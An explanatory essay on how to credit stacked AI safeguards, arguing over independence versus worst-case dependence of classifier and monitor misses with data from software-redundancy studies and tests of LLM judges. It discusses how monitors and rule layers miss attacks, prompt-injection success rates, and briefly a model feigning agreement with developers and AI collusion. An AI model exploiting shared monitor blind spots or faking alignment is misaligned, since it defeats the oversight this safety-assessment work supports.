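# Whether worst-case dependence is a defensible default for crediting AI safeguard stacks

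## What does it mean to credit a stack of safeguards?

A safeguard stack is a set of protections around an AI system, arranged so that harm gets through only if all of them miss it. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, build such stacks because no single protection catches everything. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), a paper on detecting hostile instructions in a model's input, describes the major laboratories as converging on this approach, which engineers call defence in depth.

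A company arguing that its system is safe enough to release has to estimate how much its whole stack of safeguards reduces risk. Credit is the risk reduction that the company may claim in its safety argument, for one layer or for all of them together. It depends on how often each layer fails and how often the layers fail on the same attempt. Developers seldom measure these joint failures, although they do measure how often each layer fails, so an assessor has to make an assumption about them. The assessor can assume that the failures are independent, that they overlap as much as the layers' individual failure rates allow, or something in between. Even for a small stack, this choice can change the claimed risk fiftyfold.

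### Which safeguards count as layers

A chatbot may first screen a request with an input classifier, a small model that blocks requests that look dangerous. The main model may then refuse the request. If it answers, an output classifier checks the text on its way to the user. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes defences of this kind for Anthropic's Claude. A monitor checks longer stretches of activity, including the model's tool use, and a person may review whatever it flags.

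OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its September 2026 flagship model, describes a larger arrangement that combines the model's own refusals, classifiers that read its internal activations while it writes, separate monitors for misuse and for unauthorised actions by the model, and enforcement against accounts, with manual review in some cases. An Anthropic risk report lists real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls and a bug bounty programme.

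These are inventories, and not every item in them is a layer. A bug bounty pays outsiders to report holes, which improves the other safeguards but does not itself stop any attempt. OpenAI's misuse monitor has two tiers but counts as one layer, because an attempt that either tier misses gets through. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and only those reach a slower reasoning model that decides whether to block. If the fast classifier missed 5% of harmful attempts and the reasoning model missed 10% of those that reached it, the monitor would miss 14.5%, more than either tier alone. The cascade in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) has the same structure, with a low-compute probe on the model's activations determining which exchanges a second classifier sees.

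Whether a safeguard deserves credit also depends on when it acts. The monitor for unauthorised actions runs alongside the model's work, and OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before it intervenes, so it is no barrier to those actions. Human review can also come too late. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a single-author proposal for turning AI test results into deployment decisions, gives no credit for a reviewer who cannot block or reverse the action. Nobody has yet validated the proposal in practice.

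From here on a layer means something that could, alone, have stopped the attempt. Harm then needs every layer to miss.

### Miss rates and the attempts behind them

A layer's miss rate is the share of a stated set of harmful attempts that the layer fails to stop. The joint miss rate is the share of that set that every layer in the stack fails to stop. It is easy to leave out which set a rate refers to, and doing so causes many errors.

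On OpenAI's own biology test prompts, with only the model's refusals at work, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe requests and 97.0% of dual-use ones (requests where the same answer could serve legitimate research or a weapon), which are miss rates of 0.2% and 3%. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tried its own requests on a safeguarded configuration of the model and found that it refused 82.9% of those it should have refused, a miss rate of 17.1%. These results don't contradict each other, because the two organisations chose different requests and graded the answers differently. A miss rate for Astra's biology safeguards is therefore meaningless unless it is reported with the requests it was measured on.

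How a tester builds the test set also matters. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 91.5% on its cyber jailbreak tests (jailbreaks are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI explains that attacker models wrote the prompts in another of its jailbreak sets specifically to defeat earlier models, so those models' poor scores were to be expected and do not represent real traffic.

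The measured success rate of attacks also depends on what counts as one attempt. Gray Swan, a firm that attacks AI systems to test them, estimated that hostile instructions hidden in outside content succeeded against Astra in 8.5% of cases when the attacker had 15 tries at each scenario. The rate per single try would be lower. For biological weapons, OpenAI considers a longer series of exchanges, because it worries less about one bad answer than about the repeated, tailored troubleshooting that an attacker would probably need. Account bans make sense as a safeguard against such repeated use, but very little sense against a single prompt.

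A layer's miss rate also does not apply where the layer is switched off, because there it stops nothing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on traffic from its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and that about 50,000 people had access without those classifiers.

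Some published figures also measure something other than miss rates. *Constitutional Classifiers* found that its classifiers raised refusals by only 0.38% on 5,000 ordinary conversations. That figure measures the burden on honest users, not how many attacks get through.

If an assessor takes one layer's rate from SecureBio's requests and another's from OpenAI's, the rates describe different populations, so no formula for the stack applies to them, not even a cautious one.

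### From joint miss rate to credit

Srivastava splits the expected harm from misuse into the probability that someone tries, the probability that the attempt succeeds against the controls, and the severity of a success. The joint miss rate is an upper bound on the probability of success, since an attempt that passes every layer may still fail. A stack with a joint miss rate of 5% can be credited with a twentyfold reduction in successful attempts, provided real attempts resemble those in the test.

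The most direct way to measure the joint miss rate is to attack the whole stack and count how many attacks get through. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) mostly takes this approach. Members of a red team (testers who play the attacker) try to get a representative set of harmful requests past the safeguards, and the developer plots requests fulfilled against time spent. But the developer then adjusts the curves for safeguards assessed separately, such as account banning, which again raises the question of how much those safeguards miss the same attacks as the rest of the stack.

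Counting failures also takes many trials when the claimed failure rate is low. By Srivastava's figures, a tester who sees no failures needs 29 trials to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%, 299 trials for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. The trials have to be independent draws from the attempts that the system will face. So developers often have a decent estimate for each layer but no comparably good estimate for the stack.

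### What the separate rates settle

Separate rates do not determine the joint rate, but they do confine it. For two layers with miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ on the same attempts,

$$\max(0,\; p_1+p_2-1)\;\le\;P(\text{both miss})\;\le\;\min(p_1,\,p_2)$$

and for $n$ layers,

$$\max\bigl(0,\; p_1+\dots+p_n-(n-1)\bigr)\;\le\;P(\text{all miss})\;\le\;\min(p_1,\dots,p_n).$$

These are the Fréchet bounds. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) credits them to Maurice Fréchet and Wassily Hoeffding and traces the underlying problem to George Boole in 1854.

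The upper bound on the probability that all layers miss an attempt is the smallest of their individual miss rates, because any attempt that all layers miss is also missed by the layer with the smallest rate. This bound cannot be tightened without more information, because the layers might all find the same attempts hard to catch. If attempts are ranked from easiest to hardest and each layer misses exactly the hardest ones, up to its miss rate, then every attempt missed by the layer with the smallest rate is missed by all the others too. The probability that all layers miss then equals that smallest rate.

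The lower bound follows from how much each layer catches. Layer $i$ catches a share $1-p_i$ of attempts, and together the layers catch at most the sum of those shares, so the share that gets through is at least $p_1+\dots+p_n-(n-1)$. The stack reaches this bound when no two layers catch the same attempt. If the shares caught sum to 1 or more, the layers can together catch every attempt, and the lower bound is zero.

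In the invented example used throughout, an input classifier, an output classifier and a monitor all face the same 1,000 harmful attempts. The input classifier misses 100 (10%), the output classifier 50 (5%) and the monitor 200 (20%).

| Assumption about overlap | Joint miss rate | Attempts that get through, of 1,000 | Reduction claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt escapes all three (lower bound) | 0 | 0 | total |
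| Independence | 0.1% | 1 | 1,000-fold |
| Worst-case dependence | 5% | 50 | 20-fold |

If the layers fail independently, the stack's failure rate is the product of their individual rates, 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001. Under worst-case dependence, it is the smallest of those rates, 0.05, so the stack counts as no better than its output classifier. The claimed risk differs by a factor of fifty between the two assumptions, even with the same layers and test results.

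The joint miss rate always equals the output classifier's miss rate (5%), times the share of those misses that the input classifier also misses, times the share of what remains that the monitor misses. The two unknown shares are 10% and 20% under independence, and both are 100% under worst-case dependence. The factor between the two results comes entirely from these conditional rates, which a developer could measure by running the output classifier's misses through the other layers. OpenAI reports that it trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". This is a claim about conditional rates, so refusal scores alone cannot confirm it.

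Dependence matters this much only because the layers are redundant. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) works through a caregiver robot that is safe only if all three of its layers work, with illustrative success rates of 95%, 90% and 92%. Multiplying these rates gives 78.7% for the robot, and the least favourable dependence gives 77.0%, a difference of only 1.7 percentage points. Overlap also helps such a system, because failures that coincide spoil fewer occasions than failures that are spread out. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives the general result that positive dependence is favourable when any single failure causes the damage and unfavourable when the damage requires every part to fail.

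The bound is narrower than the phrase "worst case" suggests, though. It covers every possible overlap between the layers' misses, but assumes that each layer's miss rate stays at the value measured in testing. An attacker who finds a kind of request that the test set lacked can raise those rates, and the stack's overall miss rate could then exceed 5%.

### What a default does

A default is the assumption an assessor uses where evidence is missing, so it determines who has to supply that evidence. If independence is the default, the developer in the example may claim 0.1% until somebody else demonstrates overlap, whereas under worst-case dependence the developer may claim 5% and has to produce the evidence for anything better. Srivastava makes worst-case dependence the default for pairs of controls, writing "Use unless independence is demonstrated" beside the Fréchet bounds. He also names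 a test with both controls degraded as evidence that would count.

The word "unless" makes this a default rather than a fixed rule. Under a fixed rule, the stack would keep its 5% even if only two of a thousand well-chosen attacks on the whole stack succeeded. Under a default, that evidence would lower the figure, and more limited evidence can lower it partway. Suppose a developer shows that only 1% of attempts get past both the input and output classifiers. Any attempt that gets past all three layers must get past those two, so the worst case for the stack drops from 5% to 1%, with no assumption about the monitor.

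The general method is to keep every joint distribution that fits the measurements and report the extremes. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) formulates this as a linear program for cases where no dependence model is defensible. Bhardwaj and colleagues apply a similar program to chains of AI agents. On data from a four-stage chain, increasing the number of measured statistics of joint behaviour from ten to fourteen narrowed the range of possible reliabilities by 85.7%. An assessor who starts from the worst case can therefore revise that assumption without a complete measurement.

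A rule for reporting risk is also different from a rule for deciding on deployment, and people who argue about worst-case assumptions often have only one of the two in mind. Srivastava records the test result, the assessment of the evidence and the deployment decision separately. Suppose the tolerance for the example stack is a joint miss rate of 1%, fixed in advance. Worst-case reporting gives 5%, so Srivastava would call the claim "unresolved", meaning that nobody has shown whether the stack meets the standard. His rules forbid full deployment while a claim about a high-consequence harm is unresolved, but they leave room for restricted operation under conditions. Another authority could read the same 5% and release the system anyway because the benefits are large, and a third could refuse a system with a reported 0.1%. At OpenAI, an internal safeguards report informed an advisory group's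 recommendation, and the company's leadership then determined that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. A reporting default would govern the figures in such a report but would not by itself settle the leadership's decision.

There are four serious candidates for the default. The independence assumption multiplies the layers' miss rates, a step that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested on pairs of AI agents and found inadequate. The worst-case default credits the stack with only the smallest miss rate of any single layer until evidence justifies more. A common-cause factor, borrowed from reliability engineering for redundant equipment, treats a set fraction of failures as shared by all the layers and the rest as independent. A prior over dependence assigns probabilities to the possible degrees of overlap and computes the credit from that distribution, as an average or a cautious percentile.

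## Why not assume that the layers fail independently?

Independence is the easiest of the candidate assumptions to apply. An assessor only has to multiply the layers' miss rates, without running further tests or judging how the layers interact. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) also describe independence as an often successful model for hardware, where redundant components mostly fail through separate wear.

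Assuming independence also gives developers credit for every layer they add. A new layer that misses 10% of attempts cuts the claimed joint miss rate tenfold, however many layers the stack already has. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases, far less often than a single technique with a 1% failure rate.

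Independence should be roughly right for some stacks. Suppose one layer searches a request for forbidden text patterns, and the other uses a language model to judge the request. The pattern filter misses an attack when nobody has written a pattern that matches it, and the language model misses one when it misjudges what the request would do. There is no obvious reason for both failures to happen on the same attempts.

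Many layers in current stacks are too similar for us to assume that they fail independently. Several of them may be language models, and similar layers tend to miss the same attempts.

### Why similar layers miss the same attempts

Eckhardt and Lee wrote about software for critical tasks such as flight control. One way to make such software more dependable is to have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote on each output. Eckhardt and Lee showed that separately written versions do not necessarily fail independently, because some inputs are harder to handle than others, so we cannot simply assume independence when estimating the benefit.

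Their model carries over to safeguards with a change of words. Let $\theta(x)$ be the difficulty of attempt $x$: the probability that a layer picked at random, from all the layers of one kind that developers might build, would miss it. The average of $\theta$ over all attempts is then the average miss rate $p$ of such layers. Now pick two layers separately. On a given attempt they both miss with probability $\theta(x)^2$, since nothing connects the two picks. Averaging over the attempts gives the joint miss rate:

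$$P(\text{both miss}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = p^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

The term $p^2$ is the probability that both layers would miss an attempt if they failed independently. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between attempts, and it can't be negative. Two layers of the same kind therefore miss together, on average, at least as often as independent layers would. The two rates are equal only if every attempt is equally hard.

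Suppose that 900 of 1,000 attempts are easy and 100 are hard, and that each layer misses 1% of the easy attempts and 91% of the hard ones. Each layer alone would then miss about 9 easy attempts and 91 hard ones, or 10% overall. Because nearly all the attempts that get past the first layer are hard, the second layer misses about 83 of those 100. The joint miss rate is therefore 8.3%, compared with 1% if the layers failed independently. In the formula, the squared mean contributes 1 percentage point and the variance contributes the other 7.3.

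More layers of the same kind hardly help, although the independence assumption would give each of them a tenfold credit:

| Layers of this kind | Joint miss rate under independence | Joint miss rate in the example | Joint miss rate under worst-case dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 8.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 6.9% | 10% |

With four layers, a developer who assumed independence would understate the risk almost 700-fold, while worst-case dependence would overstate it by less than half.

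Even very reliable layers can fail together far more often than independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee say that what matters is how much difficulty varies across inputs, and that it can vary a lot even when failure rates are low. They give an invented distribution, of the kind they thought reasonable to expect, in which about 99% of inputs cause no version to fail and the average failure rate is 0.02%. With five versions voting, the failure rate falls by about two orders of magnitude, while independence predicts a fall of more than five.

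A safeguard stack doesn't use voting, but the same distribution also gives the rate at which two versions both fail, about 6 inputs in a million. Assuming independence gives 0.04 in a million, which is roughly 145 times too low, while assuming worst-case dependence gives about 204 in a million, which is 34 times too high. The model is therefore evidence against independence, but it doesn't support the worst case either.

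Independence and worst-case dependence are extreme cases of the same model. The joint miss rate equals $p^2$ when all attempts are equally hard. It reaches $p$, the worst case for two layers that each have miss rate $p$, only when layers of this kind always miss some attempts and never miss the rest. The joint miss rate for real attempts presumably falls in between, at a point that depends on the variance in difficulty across attempts.

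However, the separate miss rates are not enough to calculate that variance. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the model as essentially conceptual, because it is difficult to estimate the quantities that would show how much worse a system is than independence predicts. The result is also an average over randomly picked pairs. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two particular versions may fail on entirely separate inputs, and such a pair would do better than independence predicts.

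### When the layers differ in kind

A developer can try to get such a pair on purpose. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by different methods. Each kind of layer then has its own difficulty for each attempt, $\theta_A(x)$ and $\theta_B(x)$, and the joint miss rate becomes

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_A\,p_B + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

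The covariance is positive if attempts that are hard for one kind of layer tend to be hard for the other. It can also be zero or, unlike a variance, negative.

Suppose both kinds of layer miss 91% of their 100 hard attempts and 1% of the rest, as in the earlier example. Their joint miss rate then depends on how many attempts are hard for both. If none are, the joint rate is 0.19%, about a fifth of the 1% expected under independence. If 10 are, which is the overlap expected by chance, the joint rate is exactly 1%. If the same 100 attempts are hard for both, it is 8.3%, as before.

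This is the best theoretical support for independence as a working assumption, but it is conditional, because using different methods helps only to the extent that it changes which attempts are hard to catch. A second classifier from another company, with a different architecture, may still struggle with the same cleverly disguised request. Finding out whether it does requires data.

### What happened when 27 people wrote the same program

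The classic data come from software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random test cases, a different set for each program. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million.

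Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when their individual failure rates predicted about 126 if failures were independent. The gap was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence. On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once.

The counts for individual pairs are more useful for choosing a default because they vary so much. In the million cases, version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times. Independence predicts less than one shared failure, but version 20 failed every time version 8 did. This is exactly worst-case dependence, between two programs written on opposite sides of the country. Version 24, on the other hand, failed 260 times but never together with any of the nine Virginia programs,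 where independence predicts about one shared failure in total. An assessor who knew only the separate failure rates could not have told which of these programs would fail together.

Knight and Leveson traced some of the shared failures to mistakes that more than one programmer had made. The specification called for comparing two angles, but four programmers compared their cosines, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but can give a different result in a computer's limited precision. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. In one pair of programs with this mistake, it caused 231 failures in the first and 37 in the second, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those cases. About half of all the faults they found involved two or more programs.

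They cautioned that the result concerns one application and fairly small programs, written mostly by people with little professional experience, although the version by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. They concluded that a system of redundant programs may be less reliable than independence implies, not that redundancy is useless. Fifteen years later, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modeling software design diversity*, similarly concluded that diversity can be expected to deliver some gain, that experts disagree about how much, and that the assumption of independent failures is untenable.

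### Rules and language models guarding an agent

Yang (2026) examined the same question for AI safeguards in a recent preprint, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*. The layers in the study check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database or publishing a password, before they run. The test set had 1,119 labelled actions from three collections, and 560 of the actions were ones a safeguard should block. The stack had one rule layer of 174 text patterns and four judges, which were language models that read each action and gave a verdict. Three judges were Claude models from Anthropic (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus), and the fourth was GPT-5.5.

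The table gives the results for four of the pairs. An action counts as caught if the layer blocked it or escalated it to a human.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate under independence | Measured joint miss rate | Joint miss rate under worst-case dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 10.5% |
| Opus and Sonnet | 10.5% and 17.0% | 1.8% | 8.8% | 10.5% |
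| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 10.5% |
| Rules and Sonnet | 13.4% and 17.0% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 13.4% |

For Haiku and Opus, assuming independence understates the joint miss rate almost fivefold, and assuming the worst case overstates it by a factor of two. For the rules and Opus, the independence estimate is nearly right and the worst-case estimate is about eight times too high. An assessor who applied the worst case to both pairs would give them the same credit, although Haiku and Opus let through 29 dangerous actions and the rules and Opus let through 7.

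Yang also expresses each joint miss rate as a number of independent layers. The calculation takes the geometric mean $g$ of the layers' miss rates and asks how many independent layers, each missing a share $g$ of attempts, would produce the joint miss rate that the test found:

$$n = \frac{\ln P(\text{all miss})}{\ln g}.$$

This gives 1.32 for Haiku and Opus. If escalations to a human count as misses, any two judges are worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, all four are worth 1.65, and the rule layer with a single judge is worth 1.9 to 2.1. The figure measures only how far the layers' misses overlap, not how accurate the layers are.

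Multiplying miss rates fails for the whole stack, despite the good result for the rules. All five layers missed two of the 560 actions. The product of their miss rates predicts about 0.002 such actions, which is too low by a factor of roughly a thousand, mainly because the four judges' misses overlap so heavily. Two cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but they are enough to reject that prediction. Worst-case dependence predicts 8, which is GPT-5.5's total number of misses.

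GPT-5.5's count of 8 misses treats actions escalated to a human reviewer as caught. The model escalated 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more than any other layer did. If no reviewer is there to stop those actions, its misses rise from 8 to 55 and the stack's worst-case miss rate rises from 1.4% to 9.8%, while the number of actions that all five layers miss stays at two. Under worst-case crediting, an error or a generous convention in the best layer's miss rate directly affects the stack's credit.

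### No detected overlap is weaker than independence

Yang tried to establish that rules and judges fail independently and could not, though the table may suggest that they do. The test used the odds ratio, which is the odds that the rule layer misses an action when the judge misses it, divided by the odds when the judge catches it. A ratio of 1 means independence. Before re-collecting verdicts from three of the judges, Yang chose 0.5 to 2 as the range that would count as close enough to 1, and required the 90% confidence interval to lie inside it.

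None of the four pairs met that requirement. Three of them had too little data to meet it even if the ratio had been exactly 1. The interval for the rules and Sonnet was 0.36 to 1.35, so that pair failed because its overlap might be smaller than independence implies. All four rule pairs passed a looser test, based on a correlation below 0.30. Yang discarded that test because GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, two judges whose misses clearly coincide, also passed it.

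Yang detected no overlap between the rules and the judges beyond what chance would produce, but that doesn't show there is none. Under an independence default, a developer could multiply the layers' failure rates anyway, unless testing demonstrated overlap. This is a poor default because small test sets seldom demonstrate overlap, so the less a developer tests, the less likely the multiplication is to be challenged.

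The data still justify more credit than the worst case allows. With seven joint misses in 560 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.5% to 2.6%. For attempts like the ones in the test, an assessor could therefore credit the rules and Opus with a joint miss rate of 2.6% without assuming independence. That is about a quarter of the worst-case rate of 10.5%.

The condition "like the ones in the test" is a serious restriction, though. The rule layer missed about 6% of dangerous actions in two of the collections, but its developers had tuned it on one of these and added rules in response to cases in the other. In the third collection, which covers cloud services and other areas that the standard rules were not written for, it missed 52.9%. Even if its failures are independent of the other layer's, a rule layer like this can let through about half of what the other layer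 misses.

The overlap also changes with the attempts. Yang ran the rules and the three Claude judges on 558 risky command-line snippets that another team had collected, and every layer missed most of them. On a scale where 0 is full overlap and 1 is independence, the rule pairs scored between 0.86 and 1.10 on the main test set but between 0.43 and 0.49 on this harder one. The judge pairs scored lower still on the harder set, between 0.11 and 0.19.

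Multiplying miss rates can also overstate improvements. Yang added a pack of cloud-related rules to the rule layer, which cut that layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting escalations as misses. If the layers failed independently, the stack's misses would also fall by a fifth. Yang checked the pack against every combination of three judges and found that it caught nothing they had let through. In the cloud collection, all four judges had already caught every action that the pack newly caught. Summed over the four combinations, the original rule layer caught 86 actions that the three judges had let through, while a fourth judge caught 22. Yang warns against generalising from a single rule pack, but this example shows that a layer's miss rate can fall without improving the stack.

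The study's results call for some caution because Yang is the sole author and also built the rule layer, and the three main collections come from the same project. The Opus results mix two models because Yang requested Opus 5 but the service answered 50 of 112 batches with Claude Opus 4.8. Repeating the collection with fixed model versions changed the individual miss rates substantially but preserved the contrast between rule pairs and judge pairs. The test also didn't include attacks on the layers, and an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

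### Different models make similar mistakes

In Yang's tests, using a second judge from a different company did little to reduce the overlap in misses, but using a different mechanism reduced it a lot. Yang tested a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, on two of the three collections. Its misses coincided with those of the other judges about as strongly as the Claude models' misses coincided with each other, but showed no significant overlap with the rule layer's misses.

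There is also evidence that language models in general make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different architectures.

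These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They can't be used to calculate a safeguard stack's joint miss rate, which depends on how often the layers are wrong together. A layer that can only allow or block misses a harmful attempt by allowing it, so two layers that miss the same attempt always agree. The study is better evidence for why misses are likely to overlap than for how much they overlap.

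The connection with accuracy is more worrying for anyone who stacks language models. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a different way and, according to Kim and colleagues, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A natural explanation would be that better models get the easy cases right, so their remaining errors fall on the same hard ones. If the same holds for safeguards, each generation of judges will have lower miss rates, and the product of those rates will look more impressive even as the independence assumption behind it becomes less accurate.

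However, it is unclear how much of the overlap between judges comes from shared difficulty. Yang estimated the share at 32% to 62%, depending on which other layers were used to score an action's difficulty and whether escalations counted as misses. The rest might come from something else the models have in common, or only from an imperfect measure of difficulty. An assessor can count joint misses without knowing their cause, but a developer who wants to reduce them needs to know it.

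Using one model to grade a similar one can also hide the errors they share. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it made the same mistake. A developer who relies on a language model to label which attempts were harmful could undercount joint misses in the same way, because attempts that fool both the safeguards and the labelling model would be left out.

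Testing attempt by attempt may entirely miss another kind of overlap. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for aligning AI systems (making them behave as their developers intend) with seven conditions under which the techniques might fail. They concentrated on ways of training or altering a model and left out monitoring, so few of their techniques are layers in a safeguard stack. They judged which techniques are vulnerable to which conditions by reasoning, without measuring failure rates, and they call their comparison exploratory and highly uncertain.

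According to Dung and Mai, the techniques that are cheapest to use have nearly the same weaknesses. Training on AI feedback, where one model grades another's answers, and weak-to-strong generalisation, where a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, are vulnerable to the same six of the seven conditions. Training on human feedback is vulnerable to all of these except collusion between AI systems, which requires a second system. Debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activations, have largely complementary weaknesses. Dung and Mai therefore consider that combination promising, although nobody has shown that the two work together in practice.

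One of their conditions is that a model learns early in training to feign agreement with its developers' goals. In such a model, training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering could all fail together. A developer who tested those techniques on a model without this tendency might find low failure rates and no overlap between the failures. Multiplying the rates would then give a very small estimated probability that all the techniques fail, even though the tests had never covered a model that feigns agreement.

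## What is the case for assuming the worst until dependence is measured?

Yang's tests showed that worst-case dependence can be a poor estimate of how often layers fail together. The case for using it anyway is about the burden of proof, and depends on who holds the evidence about overlap and on the consequences of a mistake.

### Why start from the worst case

The argument has four steps. The first is that an assessor can compute the upper bound from the layers' miss rates alone, without knowing how much their misses overlap. In the running example, that bound is 5%. Any smaller figure relies on a claim about overlap, which somebody has to support. This step doesn't yet favour the worst case, because an assessor can compute the lower bound of zero the same way.

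The second step is that the developer is best placed to supply the evidence and gains from a lower figure. It runs the layers and keeps the records. It needs at most 100 further runs to find out how many of the output classifier's 50 misses would also get past the other two layers. A developer that found heavy overlap would do better to withhold the result under an independence default. The worst-case default gives a developer that found little overlap a reason to publish, so an assessor can treat silence as some evidence of overlap. This step is weaker for a small company that rents its model and classifiers from a supplier and sees only the final answers.

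Third, the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the layers overlap heavily, $H$ the cost of releasing a system whose layers do, and $D$ the cost of holding back a system whose layers don't. Holding back has the lower expected cost when $\pi H > (1-\pi)D$, which means

$$\pi > \frac{D}{D+H}.$$

If a wrong release does 99 times as much harm as a wrong delay, a 1% chance that the safeguards' failures overlap heavily is enough to justify waiting. If the harms are equal, the chance has to exceed 50%. A delay can end once somebody runs the missing test, but nobody can take back working instructions for a biological weapon. For a stack that only stops a chatbot from swearing, this argument gives little reason for caution.

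The fourth step is practical, because an auditor who has the miss rates only needs to pick the smallest, and any two auditors will get the same answer. If auditors had to judge how much the layers' misses overlap, they might disagree, and the developer could argue for the more favourable estimate. Even when assuming the worst, auditors would still have to check that every layer faced the same attempts and could have stopped those attempts on its own.

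### Bounds instead of a single probability

Risk analysts made much the same case long before anyone stacked AI safeguards. In *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a 2004 report for Sandia National Laboratories, Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues criticise analysts who assume independence because they have no data on dependence. They would reverse the usual order of work, so that analysts begin with no assumption about dependence, accept that the result is a range, and narrow it as evidence comes in. They consider it healthy for the field that a range too wide to support a decision gives people a reason to collect more data.

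Probability bounds analysis carries such ranges through a calculation. It is part of the theory of imprecise probability, which uses a set of probability distributions to represent what somebody knows. *Imprecise Probabilities for Treating Uncertainty* traces the theory from George Boole to Peter Walley's work in 1991. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a different opinion. For the example stack, one member thinks no attempt ever gets past all three layers, another thinks 5% do, and others hold every view in between. Walley's *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (1999) says that sets of probabilities are more general than several popular models of ignorance but may not be informative enough for some purposes.

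Ferson and colleagues would report the whole range, from 0 to 5%, whereas the worst-case default uses only the upper end.

Their report also shows which evidence should earn a developer more credit. With only the two classifiers, whose miss rates are 10% and 5%, the possible joint miss rate is 0–5%. If an assessor learns that they tend to miss the same attempts, the range narrows to 0.5–5%, but the credit stays the same because the upper end doesn't move. If the assessor learns that their misses overlap no more than chance would produce, the range becomes 0–0.5%. The developer can then earn the credit that independence would give without proving that the layers are exactly independent.

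Ferson and colleagues accept that assuming independence is clearly warranted in many situations, and they point out that an analyst can assume it for some pairs of variables while assuming nothing about others. They also say perfect dependence may be the more reasonable assumption in some cases, such as when components come from one vendor or share a repair history.

### What a correlation coefficient leaves out

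Ferson and colleagues show that trying several correlation coefficients and reporting the worst result generally doesn't test the full uncertainty about dependence. For quantities that can take many values, infinitely many patterns of dependence share the same correlation, and a simulation uses only one of them for each coefficient. Even if the assessor varies the correlation across its full range, the results therefore cover only part of what is possible.

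In one of their examples, two quantities are each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 25, and the analyst wants to know the distribution of the sum. Learning that the correlation is zero hardly narrows the possible distributions compared with knowing nothing about dependence, and it doesn't narrow them at all for very high and very low sums.

Some classifiers give each request a danger score and block those above a threshold. Two such classifiers could have zero correlation between their scores over 1,000 attempts and still both give their lowest scores to the same 50 harmful ones, if their scores on the other attempts tended to move in opposite directions. A developer who reported only the correlation would therefore not have shown how often both classifiers miss the same harmful request.

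The problem is smaller if the developer records only whether each layer missed. For two layers with known miss rates, one correlation coefficient determines the joint miss rate, as Ferson and colleagues note, but the coefficient is easy to misread. With miss rates of 10% and 5%, the largest possible correlation is about 0.69, reached when the layer with the 10% miss rate misses everything the other layer misses. A seemingly weak correlation of 0.3 gives a joint miss rate of about 2.5%, five times the 0.5% expected under independence.

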